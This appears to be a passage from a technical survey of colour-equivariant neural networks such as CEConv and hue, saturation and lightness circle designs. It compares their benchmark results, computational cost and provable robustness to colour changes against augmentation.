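A classifier trained mostly on red cars may fail on blue ones. Invariant features avoid this by discarding colour. An equivariant network can instead apply what it learned about the shape of red cars to blue ones, while keeping the difference in hue in its features. Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues (2023) designed the Color Equivariant Convolution (CEConv) to do this. It replaces an ordinary convolution and applies each filter several times, shifted to a different hue each time.

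Networks sometimes learn hue-equivariant filters without being designed to. Chris Olah and colleagues found such filters in a network trained on ImageNet, and *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, which introduced CEConv, cites this as a motivation. CEConv builds in hue-shifted copies of each filter, so the network doesn't have to learn each copy from separate examples.

### Rotating a filter

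CEConv treats a hue shift as a rotation of RGB space about the grey axis. A rotation by an angle θ turns the colour (R, G, B) into

R′ = (cos θ + a)R + (a − b)G + (a + b)B

G′ = (a + b)R + (cos θ + a)G + (a − b)B

B′ = (a − b)R + (a + b)G + (cos θ + a)B

where a = (1 − cos θ)/3 and b = sin θ/√3. The nine coefficients form the rotation matrix H(θ). Each row adds up to one, so greys stay as they are.

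The designer chooses n evenly spaced angles, usually 0°, 120° and 240°. With these three angles, the matrix only reorders the channels. At 120°, for example, cos θ is −1/2 and a and b both equal 1/2, so every coefficient is 0 or 1 and the equations reduce to R′ = B, G′ = R and B′ = G.

A filter in the first layer of an ordinary network slides across the picture and computes a weighted sum of the pixels in a small window. It has three weights for each position in the window, one per colour channel. CEConv treats those three weights as if they were a colour and rotates them by each of the n angles. This gives n copies of the filter, but the network has to learn only one.

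Suppose a single-pixel filter has weights (1, −0.5, −0.5), so it responds to red. Its two copies have weights (−0.5, 1, −0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5, 1), and respond to green and blue. The table shows their output for an orange pixel and for the same pixel after two hue shifts.

| Picture | Pixel | Red copy | Green copy | Blue copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.8, 0.4, 0.2) | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
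| Turned by 120° | (0.2, 0.8, 0.4) | −0.4 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Turned by 240° | (0.4, 0.2, 0.8) | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0.5 |

Each hue shift moves the same three numbers along by one place. The reason is that rotations preserve dot products, so rotating a pixel c forwards has the same effect on the output as rotating the filter weights v backwards:

(H(α)c) · v = c · (H(−α)v)

If someone turns the picture by α, the copy of the filter at angle θ therefore produces

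(H(α)c) · (H(θ)v) = c · (H(θ − α)v),

which is what the copy at θ − α produced for the original picture. This holds for every pixel in the window and so for their sum. As long as α is one of the n built-in angles, the whole feature maps change places and nothing else happens to them. Abbring, van den Bos and colleagues, in *Beyond RGB*, an independent reproduction of the work, corrected a slip in the published formula for this layer, which adds up single channels where it needs whole colours. The proof doesn't depend on the slip.

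### Later layers and pooling

The next layer receives n maps for each of its input channels, in order of hue. Its filters therefore need a weight for each hue as well as for each position. If f(r) is the input at place r in the order, the output at place k is

g(k) = Σ f(r) · u((r − k) mod n),

summed over r from 1 to n. The weights u depend only on the difference r − k. Each output uses the same n weights, moved along by one place, so when the inputs all move along by one place, the outputs do too.

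Such a filter can learn a relation between colours. A filter that responds to a red spot on green, for example, automatically has copies that respond to a green spot on blue and a blue spot on red. Lengyel and colleagues examined the image patches that most strongly activated the filters of a network trained on flower images, and found that the copies of each filter responded to the same shape in different colours.

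CEConv also requires a small change to input normalisation. Networks usually subtract a separate mean from each colour channel and divide by a separate standard deviation. After that, a hue shift would no longer be a rotation about the grey axis, so CEConv networks use one mean and one standard deviation for all three channels. Lengyel and colleagues found that this change did not affect accuracy.

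Group pooling comes after the last CEConv layer and keeps the largest of the n values for each channel. In the table, that value is 0.5 in every row. The label therefore cannot change when every hue in the picture is rotated by 120° or 240°. When Lengyel and colleagues removed the pooling and passed all the maps to the final classification layer, the network became as sensitive to hue shifts as an ordinary one.

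A network that pools over three hue angles can still use colour. It is forced to give two pictures the same label only if they differ by a hue shift of exactly 120° or 240°. It therefore cannot distinguish a plain red card from a plain green one, whose hues are 120° apart, but it can tell a lemon from a lime by colour because their hues differ by much less than 120°. It can also use contrasts within a picture, such as a yellow centre in a purple flower.

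Because the filters cover small windows, recolouring one object shifts the features inside that object by one place and leaves those in the background unchanged. This helped in a 2024 test by Yang and colleagues on pictures of computer-drawn solids in front of coloured walls. When only the solid had a hue outside the training range, an ordinary network mislabelled 26.66% of the pictures, while a three-rotation CEConv network mislabelled 0.05%. Lengyel and colleagues had also considered running whole hue-shifted pictures through one ordinary network and combining the results at the end, but their first experiments were unpromising.

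A hybrid network uses CEConv only in its early stages, then pools over the hue shifts and continues with ordinary convolutions. ResNet-18, the network in most of the experiments, has four stages, each a group of layers, and its hybrid versions use CEConv in the first one, two or three. The network is still invariant to the three hue shifts, because the later layers receive the same input whichever shift is applied. Lengyel and colleagues expected sharing across colours to matter less in the later layers, where it also adds the most overhead.

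### Why other angles are only approximate

More rotations would cover the colour wheel more finely, but most angles produce colours that a picture can't store. A 60° rotation turns pure red into (0.67, 0.67, −0.33). Clipping the negative value gives (0.67, 0.67, 0), and rotating that back by 60° gives (0.89, 0.22, 0.22), a duller red. The clipped picture is no longer an exact rotation of the original, so its feature maps aren't an exact reordering either. When Yang and colleagues rotated pictures and then turned them back, the average error exceeded 7% for every number of rotations they tried except one and three.

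An experiment in *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks* suggests that the problem comes from clipping the rotated test pictures. In networks with two to ten rotations, accuracy peaked at each built-in angle, but the peaks differed in height. When Lengyel and colleagues rotated the test pictures without clipping them, all the peaks became equally high. Yang and colleagues instead attribute the problem to the filters, whose rotated weights may not form valid colours, but a filter weight can be negative without harm.

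Exact equivariance also depends on how a hue shift is defined. The HSV hue slider and the rotation agree only at multiples of 120°, so a network with four rotations is not exactly equivariant to the slider's 90° shift. Three is the only number of rotations above one for which the two definitions agree at every built-in angle.

The practical effect of the error seems to be small. Yang and colleagues also tested the computer-drawn pictures with unfamiliar hues throughout. The error rates were 51.25% for the ordinary network, 0.02% for CEConv with three rotations, and 0.60% for CEConv with four. On coloured digits with unfamiliar hues, they were 57.38%, 1.83% and 3.09%. The four-rotation network also did worse than the three-rotation network on digits in familiar hues, at 3.04% against 1.79%, so clipping may not fully explain its higher error rates. Yang and colleagues avoid the mismatch by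 shifting the hue of the picture instead of the filters.

### Coloured digits

Lengyel and colleagues designed two experiments to show when equivariance helps, both using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In the first, the digits are red, green or blue on a grey background, and the network classifies each picture by both digit and colour, which makes 30 classes. The training set has only 1,514 pictures, spread very unevenly over the classes, so a digit may be common in one colour and rare in another. The test set has 250 pictures of each class.

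A CEConv network without pooling scored 91.35%, averaged over ten runs, and an ordinary network with about as many parameters scored 71.59%. The gain was largest for the classes with the fewest training pictures. One would expect this if the network used, say, its many green sevens to learn the shape of its few blue ones.

The invariant networks did poorly, as expected when colour is part of the label. An ordinary network given grayscale pictures scored 24.19%, and a CEConv network with pooling scored 29.43%. A network that recognised every digit but guessed its colour would score 33.3%. A grayscale network could in principle do better than that, because pure red, green and blue have different lumas. This one may have fallen short because it had so few pictures to learn from.

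Abbring and colleagues repeated the experiment with newly generated data and got accuracies of 85.2% for CEConv and 66.8% for the ordinary network. The ordinary network was much quicker to train, so they widened it from 20 channels to 70 to make the training times comparable, which raised its accuracy by 0.1 points. CEConv's advantage on this task therefore doesn't come from the extra computation.

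In the second experiment, the network has to identify only the digit. Each of the ten digits has its own typical hue, 36° from the next, and the hue of each picture varies randomly around it with standard deviation σ. Colour predicts the digit perfectly when σ is zero, less well as σ grows, and not at all when σ is very large. The training set has 1,000 pictures.

CEConv without pooling beat the ordinary network at every σ, and the pooled version did better still once σ reached 48°. Lengyel and colleagues' published code lists 36° as the next lower setting, so hue invariance became an advantage somewhere between the two. Around there, the spread of hues within one digit begins to exceed the 36° gap between neighbouring digits. Beyond that point, a network that preserves hue information uses part of its capacity to represent noise.

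The grayscale network did much worse than the pooled one in this experiment. Its accuracy ranged from 89.89% when colour identified the digit to 79.94% when colour was random. Lengyel and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the small hue differences that survive pooling over three angles.

Lieuw A Soe (2023), in *Color Equivariant Object Detection*, put the same layers into Faster R-CNN, an object detector. The layers improved its results on pictures of coloured digits, especially where the colours varied a lot. The experiments on photographs were small, and Lieuw A Soe leaves realistic tests to future work.

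### Photographs

The hue-shift benchmark that included CIConv-W also compares ordinary ResNets with CEConv versions. All the CEConv networks use three rotations and pooling. Lengyel and colleagues made them narrower to give them about as many parameters as the ordinary ones. Each cell again gives accuracy on the original pictures, then average accuracy over the shifts.

| Collection | Ordinary network | CEConv throughout | Hybrid, first two stages |
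|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers-102 | 66.79 / 13.41 | 68.18 / 33.33 | 68.38 / 33.32 |
| Stanford Cars | 76.54 / 55.59 | 76.22 / 67.16 | 77.06 / 68.17 |
| Caltech-101 | 71.61 / 51.14 | 70.16 / 62.17 | 71.50 / 64.51 |
| STL-10 | 83.80 / 67.60 | 84.24 / 78.25 | 84.50 / 77.80 |
| Cats and dogs | 69.87 / 37.56 | 70.24 / 54.02 | 70.34 / 51.14 |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.69 / 85.26 | 93.71 / 90.90 | 93.94 / 91.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.28 / 47.01 | 71.37 / 59.04 | 72.20 / 62.11 |
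| ImageNet | 69.71 / 54.72 | 66.85 / 56.90 | 70.02 / 62.26 |

On unaltered images, the hybrid matched or beat the ordinary network on every dataset except Caltech-101, where it scored 0.11 points lower. Under hue shifts, it gained 6 to 20 points. Its 0.3-point lead on the original ImageNet images means little, because Lengyel and colleagues report no spread across training runs for that dataset.

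On ImageNet, a network with CEConv in one stage scored 70.05% on original images and 63.02% on hue-shifted ones, and both scores fell with each further CEConv stage. This is probably partly because narrowing the network leaves a fully equivariant version with fewer distinct filters for a task with 1,000 classes.

Accuracy varies widely between angles, which the averages don't show. On flowers, CEConv was most accurate at −120°, 0° and 120°, where the invariance is exact, so it must have scored about 68% at all three. Its average was only 33.33%, so its accuracy at the angles in between must have been far lower, and an attacker would choose one of these in-between angles.

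Later tests on unaltered images have been less favourable. Yang and colleagues retested three-rotation CEConv on six of the datasets to compare it with their own design. Its error was lower than an ordinary network's on cars (23.97% against 25.41%) and on cats and dogs (31.08% against 31.52%). It was higher on the other four, by almost six points on STL-10 (24.29% against 18.59%) and by one to three points on the other three.

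CEConv also made almost no difference on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from five hospitals. The error was 28.76% with CEConv and 28.91% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The hospitals' images differ mainly in saturation, which hue rotations don't address.

Lengyel and colleagues suggest predicting where CEConv will help from how strongly the units of an ordinary network depend on particular colours, averaged over the network for each dataset. Datasets with a high average benefited from CEConv even in the network's late stages, and the others did not. Abbring and colleagues repeated the test on the datasets with the highest and lowest averages, flowers (0.70) and STL-10 (0.38), and saw the same tendency with smaller differences. They suspect that the benefit is substantial only for datasets like flowers, and only when training also includes random hue changes.

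### Random hue changes in training

Those random changes, called colour jitter, are the obvious alternative and require less computation. The benchmark used the strongest setting, which randomly shifts a training picture's hues by up to half the colour wheel in either direction. The table gives the average accuracy of networks trained with jitter, under the same hue shifts as before.

| Collection | Ordinary network | CEConv throughout | Hybrid, first two stages |
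|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers-102 | 68.44 | 73.86 | 71.44 |
| Stanford Cars | 80.65 | 79.79 | 80.28 |
| Caltech-101 | 73.61 | 73.57 | 73.03 |
| STL-10 | 83.71 | 84.02 | 84.31 |
| Cats and dogs | 72.30 | 72.94 | 72.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.91 | 93.39 | 93.80 |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.12 | 71.06 | 71.33 |
| ImageNet | 67.10 | 64.52 | 68.74 |

On all eight datasets, an ordinary network trained with jitter was more accurate under hue shifts than any CEConv network trained without it. On the flowers dataset, jitter alone raised accuracy from 13.41% to 68.44%, while CEConv alone raised it to 33.33%. Jitter is the better choice for a defender who can use only one of the two, at least against hue shifts of the whole image.

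Adding CEConv to jitter gained a further 5.4 points on flowers and about 2 on CIFAR-100. The hybrid gained 1.6 points on ImageNet. Elsewhere the differences were under a point, and the ordinary network did slightly better on cars and Caltech-101.

The flower results also help show how much accuracy a network loses by discarding colour. Lengyel and colleagues report that jitter brought the ordinary network to about the level of one trained on grayscale flowers. That puts the grayscale network near 68%, roughly the same as an ordinary colour network on unaltered pictures. But CEConv with jitter scored higher than all the other networks at every hue shift. A network trained on every hue can't rely on a flower's true colour, so the extra accuracy probably comes from contrasts between colours, such as petals against leaves, and from sharing filters across hues.

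CEConv also needs less hue jitter than an ordinary network. With three built-in angles, no hue shift is more than 60° from the nearest one, so random shifts of up to about 60° either way should fill the gaps. This matches the experiments, where a range of 36° either way already widened the peaks considerably and going beyond 72° brought no clear improvement. Abbring and colleagues found that the ordinary network needed the full 180° for stable accuracy across the wheel, and that even 144° was too little.

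Other kinds of augmentation don't substitute for hue jitter. AugMix, which trains on blends of several altered copies of each picture, raised the ordinary network to 75.49% on unaltered flowers but only to 15.99% under hue shifts. Adding CEConv brought the scores to 78.10% and 41.43%. In *On Color and Symmetries for Data Efficient Deep Learning*, Lengyel makes the general claim that augmentation remains necessary wherever equivariance is only approximate.

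### Computation and channel width

A CEConv layer with n hue rotations produces n maps for every channel. With three rotations, a direct implementation of a hidden layer would have three times the parameters of an ordinary layer with the same number of channels and need nine times the multiplications. CEConv reduces both by splitting each filter into a spatial pattern shared by all hues and a set of weights that mix channels and hues at a single point. For filters k pixels wide, the layer then has n/k² + 1 times the parameters of an ordinary layer and needs n²/k² + n times the multiplications. With three rotations and the usual width of three pixels, these factors are 1.33 and 4.

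Lengyel and colleagues kept every version of ResNet-18 between 11.4 and 11.8 million parameters by reducing the number of channels. The table shows the computation and width (the number of channels in the first stage) of each version with three rotations.

| CEConv stages | Multiply-add operations (billions) | Width |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 64 |
| 1 | 5.66 | 63 |
| 2 | 7.37 | 63 |
| 3 | 8.80 | 61 |
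| 4 | 10.32 | 55 |

The fully equivariant network uses 2.9 times as many operations as the ordinary one, and the two-stage hybrid uses about twice as many. The fully equivariant network's first stage produces 165 maps from only 55 independent channels. Having fewer independent channels reduces accuracy on tasks where sharing across hues isn't useful.

Operation counts are a poor guide to running time, and Lengyel dismisses them as "of no practical use" in his dissertation propositions. Abbring and colleagues timed the networks on flowers. CEConv took about 2.3 times as long as the ordinary network to classify the test pictures, and the ordinary network trained about 50% faster. Jitter made training take about six times as long, though they suspect this was due to how their program generated the altered pictures. Jitter adds no time to classification after training.

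More rotations improve the results on both original and hue-shifted pictures of flowers. Abbring and colleagues recorded a highest accuracy of 70.3% with one rotation, 72.4% with five and 74.6% with ten. But the number of multiplications grows with the square of the number of rotations, and at ten the factor for a layer is about 21 instead of 4. In 2026, Yang and colleagues still named the amount of computation as the main limitation of their newer colour-equivariant network.

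## Equivariance to hue, saturation and lightness by shifting the input image

CEConv is exact with three rotations but only approximate with most other numbers, because rotated colours can fall outside the range an image can store and get clipped. The network that Yang and colleagues presented at ICLR 2025 leaves the filters unchanged and shifts the input image's colours instead. This removes the clipping error for hue. It also allows equivariance to saturation and lightness, though the 2025 network achieves this only approximately. A 2026 network corrects part of that approximation.

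### Shifting the picture

The lifting layer makes n copies of the picture, turns the hues of copy k by k × 360°/n in HSL, and runs the same filters over every copy. Write H(k)x for the picture x with its hues turned by k steps, and ψ for a filter. The feature map for copy k is then

f(k) = ψ ∗ H(k)x,

where ∗ stands for convolution. If someone has already turned the picture's hues by m steps, copy k has turned by k + m steps in total, and its feature map is

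ψ ∗ H(k)H(m)x = ψ ∗ H(k + m)x = f(k + m),

counting k + m around the circle. The maps move by m places and are otherwise unchanged. Later layers can then use the same kind of cyclic filter as CEConv.

The proof requires only that two successive hue shifts equal a single hue shift. This holds because hue is an angle and an HSL hue shift doesn't change saturation or lightness, so it always produces a colour that an image can store. For example, shifting pure red by 60° gives yellow, (1, 1, 0), and shifting it back gives pure red again. Apart from rounding, the method is therefore exact for any number of copies, as long as the shift is one of the built-in angles.

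An HSL hue shift is identical to an HSV one, since both keep each pixel's largest and smallest channel values. A network that uses four hue-shifted copies of the input image is therefore exactly equivariant to a 90° shift of the hue slider, unlike CEConv with four rotations.

Yang and colleagues report an equivariance error more than a thousand times smaller than CEConv's. This error is the mismatch between the features of a colour-shifted image and the original image's features shifted by the corresponding number of positions. The difference in accuracy was much smaller. On digits in unfamiliar hues, their network had an error rate of about 2%, similar to that of CEConv with three rotations.

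Shifting the filters in HSV instead of the input image does not work, because a filter's weights are not a colour and a negative weight can wrap around to a large positive hue. In Abbring and colleagues' tests on pictures of flowers, accuracy peaked only at the original hue when they shifted the filters, but at 0°, 120° and 240° when they shifted the pictures.

They also tried LAB, a colour space designed to match human vision, in which a hue shift is a rotation in a plane. That network kept its accuracy when the test images' hues were shifted by 120° in LAB, but barely improved on an ordinary network when they were shifted in RGB or HSV, so equivariance to one definition of a hue shift evidently does not carry over to another.

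### Saturation and lightness as translations

Saturation and lightness are harder to handle than hue because their scales have ends. The 2025 network treats a saturation shift as a translation, adding the same amount to every pixel's saturation and clipping any value outside the range. Suppose it makes three copies of the image, with shifts of −0.5, 0 and +0.5. The table shows the copies of a pixel with a saturation of 0.7, before and after someone lowers that saturation by 0.5.

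| Pixel's saturation | Copy at −0.5 | Copy at 0 | Copy at +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 (clipped) |
| 0.2 | 0.0 (clipped) | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The values 0.2 and 0.7 move along by one place, as equivariance requires, but the 1.0 drops off one end and a new value appears at the other. Clipping also loses information, since raising 0.7 by 0.5 and then lowering it by 0.5 gives 0.5 instead of 0.7. When Yang and colleagues lowered a picture's saturation by 0.75 in this way and raised it again, the result differed from the original by an average of 8.65 levels out of 255.

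The later layers add another error. They shift their filters along the list of copies and fill the vacated places with zeros, which Yang and colleagues identify as the main source of the mismatch. With more copies, the zeros take up a smaller share of the list. But more copies also mean fewer filters if the number of parameters stays the same, so reducing the equivariance error this way can lower accuracy.

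Abbring and colleagues built a similar network in HSV, with five saturation shifts from −1 to +1, and found no equivariant behaviour on flower images. Shifting value did not produce it either. Changing a flower's saturation might change its apparent species, so they repeated the saturation test on tissue images, where saturation should not affect the diagnosis. The results were similar, and they suspect clipping caused this. Random saturation changes during training improved robustness more than the equivariant layers did.

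Hosseini and Poovendran's search changes saturation in HSV, not HSL. Reducing the saturation of pure red to zero gives white if HSV value is held fixed, as in their search, but mid-grey if HSL lightness is held fixed. A network built for HSL saturation shifts is therefore not equivariant to the search's saturation shifts, even before clipping.

### From an interval to a circle

The network that Yang and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, another machine-learning conference, removes the ends of the scale by bending it into a circle. An angle θ represents each saturation s between 0 and 1:

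s = ½ + ½ sin θ

A shift now adds to θ instead of to s. With four copies, the shifts are 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. A pixel with a saturation of 0.75 has an angle of 30°, so its copies have saturations of 0.75, 0.93, 0.25 and 0.07. Adding another 90° moves each value one place along this list, and the value at the end wraps around, so the layers need no clipping or zeros.

Going once around the circle passes each saturation twice, once going up and once going down, which is why the paper calls the construction a double cover. Lightness has its own circle, with l = sin(θ/2). Hue is already circular, and the three circles together form a three-dimensional torus, hence the name "hypertoroidal" network. The lightness copies can look strange, since the four copies of a white background are white, grey, black and grey.

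Yang and colleagues measured the saturation equivariance error as the difference between the two sets of features divided by their sum, so zero means an exact match. Averaged over networks with 3 to 15 copies, the error was 0.445 for the 2025 design and 0.00000466 for the new one. They attribute the new design's remaining error to limited numerical precision.

Some copies are redundant. For example, a pixel with a saturation of exactly 0.5 has copies at 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, so one of the four duplicates another. Fewer than 1% of pixels had such a value in each of the six photograph collections examined.

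### A slider shift is not a turn of the circle

The paper describes the network as perfectly equivariant to shifts in hue, saturation and lightness. For saturation, the proof covers changes that rotate every pixel by the same angle on the circle. An ordinary saturation slider is a different operation because it adds the same amount to every pixel. The table compares adding 0.25 with a rotation of 30°.

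| Saturation | Angle | After adding 0.25 | Turn this requires | After a 30° turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −90° | 0.25 | 60° | 0.07 |
| 0.25 | −30° | 0.50 | 30° | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0° | 0.75 | 30° | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 30° | 1.00 | 60° | 0.93 |
| 1.00 | 90° | 1.00 (clipped) | 0° | 0.93 |

Adding 0.25 to the saturation requires a turn of 0°, 30° or 60°, depending on the pixel. For a small addition δ to a saturation s, the turn is about δ/√(s(1 − s)) radians, which is smallest at s = 0.5 and grows steeply towards 0 and 1. In a photograph with many different saturations, adding a constant is therefore not one element of the circle group, and the proof does not apply to it. The same is true of lightness, where adding 0.25 turns a black pixel by 29° and one with a lightness of 0.75 by 83°.

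The built-in turns change colours in ways that no slider does. For example, a 180° turn replaces the saturation s with 1 − s, which makes dull colours vivid and vice versa.

A second gap is that image files store colours, not positions on the circle, so a saturation of 0.93 could mean 60° or 120°. Suppose someone turns a pixel with a saturation of 0.75 from 30° to 120° and saves the picture. If the network then reads 0.93 as 60°, its copies are 0.93, 0.75, 0.07 and 0.25. Equivariance requires 0.93, 0.25, 0.07 and 0.75, the same values in the opposite order around the circle. Pixels that started below 0.5 keep the right order under this turn, so only some pixels are reversed and the features of the whole picture no longer match. The tiny measured error presumably comes from a test that kept track of the angles.

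"Perfect" therefore fairly describes the algebra on the circle, but not how the network responds to ordinary changes of saturation and lightness in stored images. Its robustness to those changes has to be measured experimentally.

Yang and colleagues shifted the saturation of test pictures from 3D Shapes, the collection of computer-drawn solids on which CEConv had done well with unfamiliar hues. With shifts in multiples of 0.125, the ordinary network mislabelled 41.40% of pictures, and the 2025 and 2026 networks mislabelled none. With arbitrary shifts, the error rates were 42.20%, 0.04% and zero. On these simple drawings, the 2025 network's translation design, despite its large equivariance error, was almost as accurate as the 2026 network's circle.

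When hue, saturation and lightness all shifted at random, the error was 55.40% for the ordinary network, 9.76% for the 2025 network and zero for the 2026 network with four copies of each kind. The 2025 network had copies for hue and saturation only, because its design does not support saturation and lightness together. Its higher error may therefore come from the missing lightness copies rather than from clipping.

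### Tissue from an unfamiliar hospital

Saturation equivariance helped most on Camelyon17, the tissue images on which CEConv made almost no difference. The task is to decide whether a patch of stained lymph-node tissue contains a tumour. The networks are trained on images from three hospitals and tested on images from a different one, where the stain may be stronger or weaker.

*Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023) shows with histograms that, in the training hospitals, the average colours of patches with and without tumours differ enough for a network to learn a simple colour threshold as a shortcut. Such a threshold can fail when the stain changes. The table gives error rates from Yang and colleagues, averaged over five training runs.

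| Network | Copies | Error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 1 | 28.91 |
| Hue | 4 | 27.53 |
| Saturation, translation (2025) | 3 | 16.08 |
| Saturation, circle (2026) | 4 | 12.11 |
| Lightness, circle | 4 | 21.88 |
| Saturation and lightness, circle | 16 | 16.70 |
| Hue and saturation, circle | 16 | 20.95 |
| All three, circle | 64 | 19.97 |

Equivariance to saturation, which varies most between the hospitals, more than halved the error. Adding hue or lightness gave worse results than using saturation alone. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because they kept the number of parameters fixed, so each additional set of copies left the network with fewer filters.

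Results on Camelyon17 are unusually noisy. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found that models with 95% accuracy on hospitals seen in training ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% on a new one. *WILDS* (2020), which includes this version of the task, specifies ten training runs instead of its usual three. The drop from 28.91% to 12.11% is too large to be noise. The four-point difference between the two saturation networks is less certain and may partly come from the extra copy.

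Varying the stain during training may work as well as equivariance, or better. In *Physics-Grounded Adversarial Stain Augmentation with Calibrated Coverage Guarantees* (2026), a network trained with strong random changes of stain colour reached 88.4% accuracy (11.6% error). Searching for the most damaging stain changes at each training step raised accuracy to 93.9%. The comparison with equivariance is rough, because that study used a different network and tested on hospital 2, while Yang and colleagues list hospital 1 as their test set.

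### Dim light and darkened photographs

For lightness, Yang and colleagues used small NORB, a collection of grayscale pictures of toys taken under six lighting conditions. They trained on medium lighting and tested on all three levels. The table gives error rates in per cent.

| Network | Medium | Dim | Bright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 8.32 | 37.70 | 33.88 |
| Lightness, translation, 3 copies | 7.31 | 34.83 | 36.43 |
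| Lightness, circle, 3 copies | 5.36 | 14.42 | 31.53 |
| Lightness, circle, 16 copies | 5.66 | 11.09 | 24.32 |

This comparison is the best evidence for the circle, because the two three-copy networks differ mainly in how they treat the ends of the scale. In dim light, the circle cut the error from 34.83% to 14.42%. It helped much less in bright light, where even a network with 16 copies mislabelled almost a quarter of the pictures.

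The advantage disappeared on darkened photographs. Yang and colleagues lowered the lightness of test images from six datasets by 0.5, half the full range. Each cell gives the error in per cent. The translation network used three copies, and the hue and circle networks used four.

| Collection | Ordinary | Hue | Lightness, translation | Lightness, circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36.79 | 39.81 | 25.62 | 25.33 |
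| CIFAR-100 | 69.39 | 74.83 | 51.34 | 52.57 |
| STL-10 | 56.92 | 53.45 | 40.13 | 38.01 |
| Caltech-101 | 73.91 | 72.17 | 49.55 | 50.41 |
| Cats and dogs | 80.61 | 75.38 | 64.04 | 66.40 |
| Stanford Cars | 83.68 | 76.19 | 66.51 | 81.42 |

The CIFAR-10 row shows that the benefit of equivariance is narrow. When the pictures became darker, the hue-equivariant network's error was three points higher than the ordinary network's, a gap within the variation between runs. The lightness-equivariant network made about a third fewer errors. A defender who builds in hue equivariance should therefore expect no protection from a change in lightness.

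Equivariance to lightness did not make the networks insensitive to it either. Darkening the original CIFAR-10 pictures raised the circle network's error by almost 16 percentage points from 9.46%. Lowering every pixel's lightness by the same amount is not a rotation of the circle. If the program clipped the results at zero, as the 2025 design does, it also turned every pixel below half lightness black, and no network could recover the lost detail.

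The older translation network did better than the circular version on four of the six collections, including by 15 points on cars. Most of the gain on photographs therefore seems to come from giving the network copies of each image at several levels of lightness, rather than from joining the ends of the scale.

The results for saturation were more mixed. When Yang and colleagues lowered saturation by 0.5, the circle network for saturation beat the translation network on four datasets and the ordinary network on five. Its gain over the ordinary network was nine points on STL-10 but only 0.1 points on CIFAR-10, and on cars its error was higher, at 42.91% against 37.34%.

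The paper says its networks consistently outperform augmentation on the shifted pictures, but its figures include an exception. On desaturated Caltech-101 pictures, an ordinary network trained with AugMix had an error of 35.53%, compared with 40.02% for the paper's best network. Each of these tests applied one fixed change to every picture, so none involved an attacker.

### The price of the copies

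The number of copies multiplies when a network covers more than one property. With four copies each for hue, saturation and lightness, every layer after the first handles 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations. The table shows the effect Yang and colleagues measured on training a ResNet-18.

| Properties covered | Copies | Memory (MiB) | Training steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1,030 | 19.4 |
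| Hue | 4 | 2,739 | 11.3 |
| Hue and saturation | 16 | 9,480 | 5.2 |
| Hue, saturation and lightness | 64 | 32,842 | 1.6 |

Covering hue, saturation and lightness together required 32 times the memory of the ordinary network, and training took 12 times as long. The 2025 network needs about the same memory and training time for one or two properties, so the circle adds little to either.

Using more shifted copies for a single property can also reduce accuracy. In an experiment with coloured digits, Yang and colleagues trained on hues from 0° to 120° and tested on the remaining hues. The error was lowest with four hue copies, at 1.96%, and rose to 9.19% with twenty. To keep the number of parameters constant, they cut the channels in the last feature map from 20 to 6.

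They also acknowledge that colour equivariance can lower accuracy when the colours at test time barely differ from those in training. Their results on unaltered photographs support this. The hue-equivariant network's error was one to three points higher than the ordinary network's on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, though it was five points lower on cars and four points lower on cats and dogs.

The circle networks for saturation and lightness both did worse than the ordinary network on every collection except cars. The largest loss was on cats and dogs, where lightness equivariance raised the error by almost ten percentage points, to 41.30%. One likely reason is that pooling over the copies at the end of the network discards some information about how dark an animal's coat is, which helps to tell breeds apart.

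## What invariance and equivariance guarantee against an attacker

None of the tests of colour-equivariant networks described so far involved an attacker who searches for the most damaging change. Some sets of changes don't need such a test, because a one-line proof shows that the search must fail.

### The guarantee and its proof

Let G be a set of colour changes, such as all the ways of multiplying the three channels by positive gains. If a classifier F is exactly invariant to G, then F(Tx) = F(x) for every image x and every T in G, so an attacker who can use only changes from G can't change the label. This holds however the attacker chooses T, so white-box access and unlimited computing power don't help. Chaining changes doesn't help either, since F(T₂T₁x) = F(T₁x) = F(x).

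Most attackers can also make changes outside G. If S is such a change and T comes after it, then F(TSx) = F(Sx), so T adds nothing. T can matter when it comes first. Suppose the classifier uses gray-world normalisation, which cancels changes of exposure. The attacker multiplies every value by c and then adds noise δ. The classifier returns

F(cx + δ) = F(c(x + δ/c)) = F(x + δ/c).

Halving the exposure (c = 1/2) is harmless by itself, but it doubles the effective noise, so noise of 8 levels has the same effect as noise of 16 levels on the original picture.

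Laidlaw and Feizi prove that if a grayscale picture is not too dark, rescaling its brightness and then adding a smaller amount of noise can produce pictures that neither step could produce alone. Combined attacks were also much stronger in their experiments. A CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training against noise, scored 59.2% under ReColorAdv, 53.6% under noise and 22.0% under both.

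### What each design covers

The table lists the changes that each design provably blocks, as long as no value is clipped or rounded. The last column counts the independent directions in which an attacker can change a CIFAR-10 picture without affecting the label, out of 3,072 in total (three for each of the 1,024 pixels).

| Design | Changes that cannot alter the label | Directions blocked |
|---|---|---|
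| Grayscale conversion | Any change that keeps each pixel's luma, even if it differs from pixel to pixel | 2,048 |
| Cross colour ratios of all three channel pairs, without RGB input | One gain per channel, plus a separate brightness factor for each pixel | 1,026 |
| Gray-world normalisation or offset-equivariant network | One gain per channel | 3 |
| CIConv-W | One brightness factor for the whole picture | 1 |
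| CEConv with n angles, pooled | Rotations about the grey axis by multiples of 360°/n | 0 |
| Network with n hue-shifted copies of the picture, pooled | Shifts of the hue slider by multiples of 360°/n | 0 |
| Saturation or lightness circle, pooled | No ordinary slider shift | 0 |
| Any equivariant network without pooling | None | 0 |

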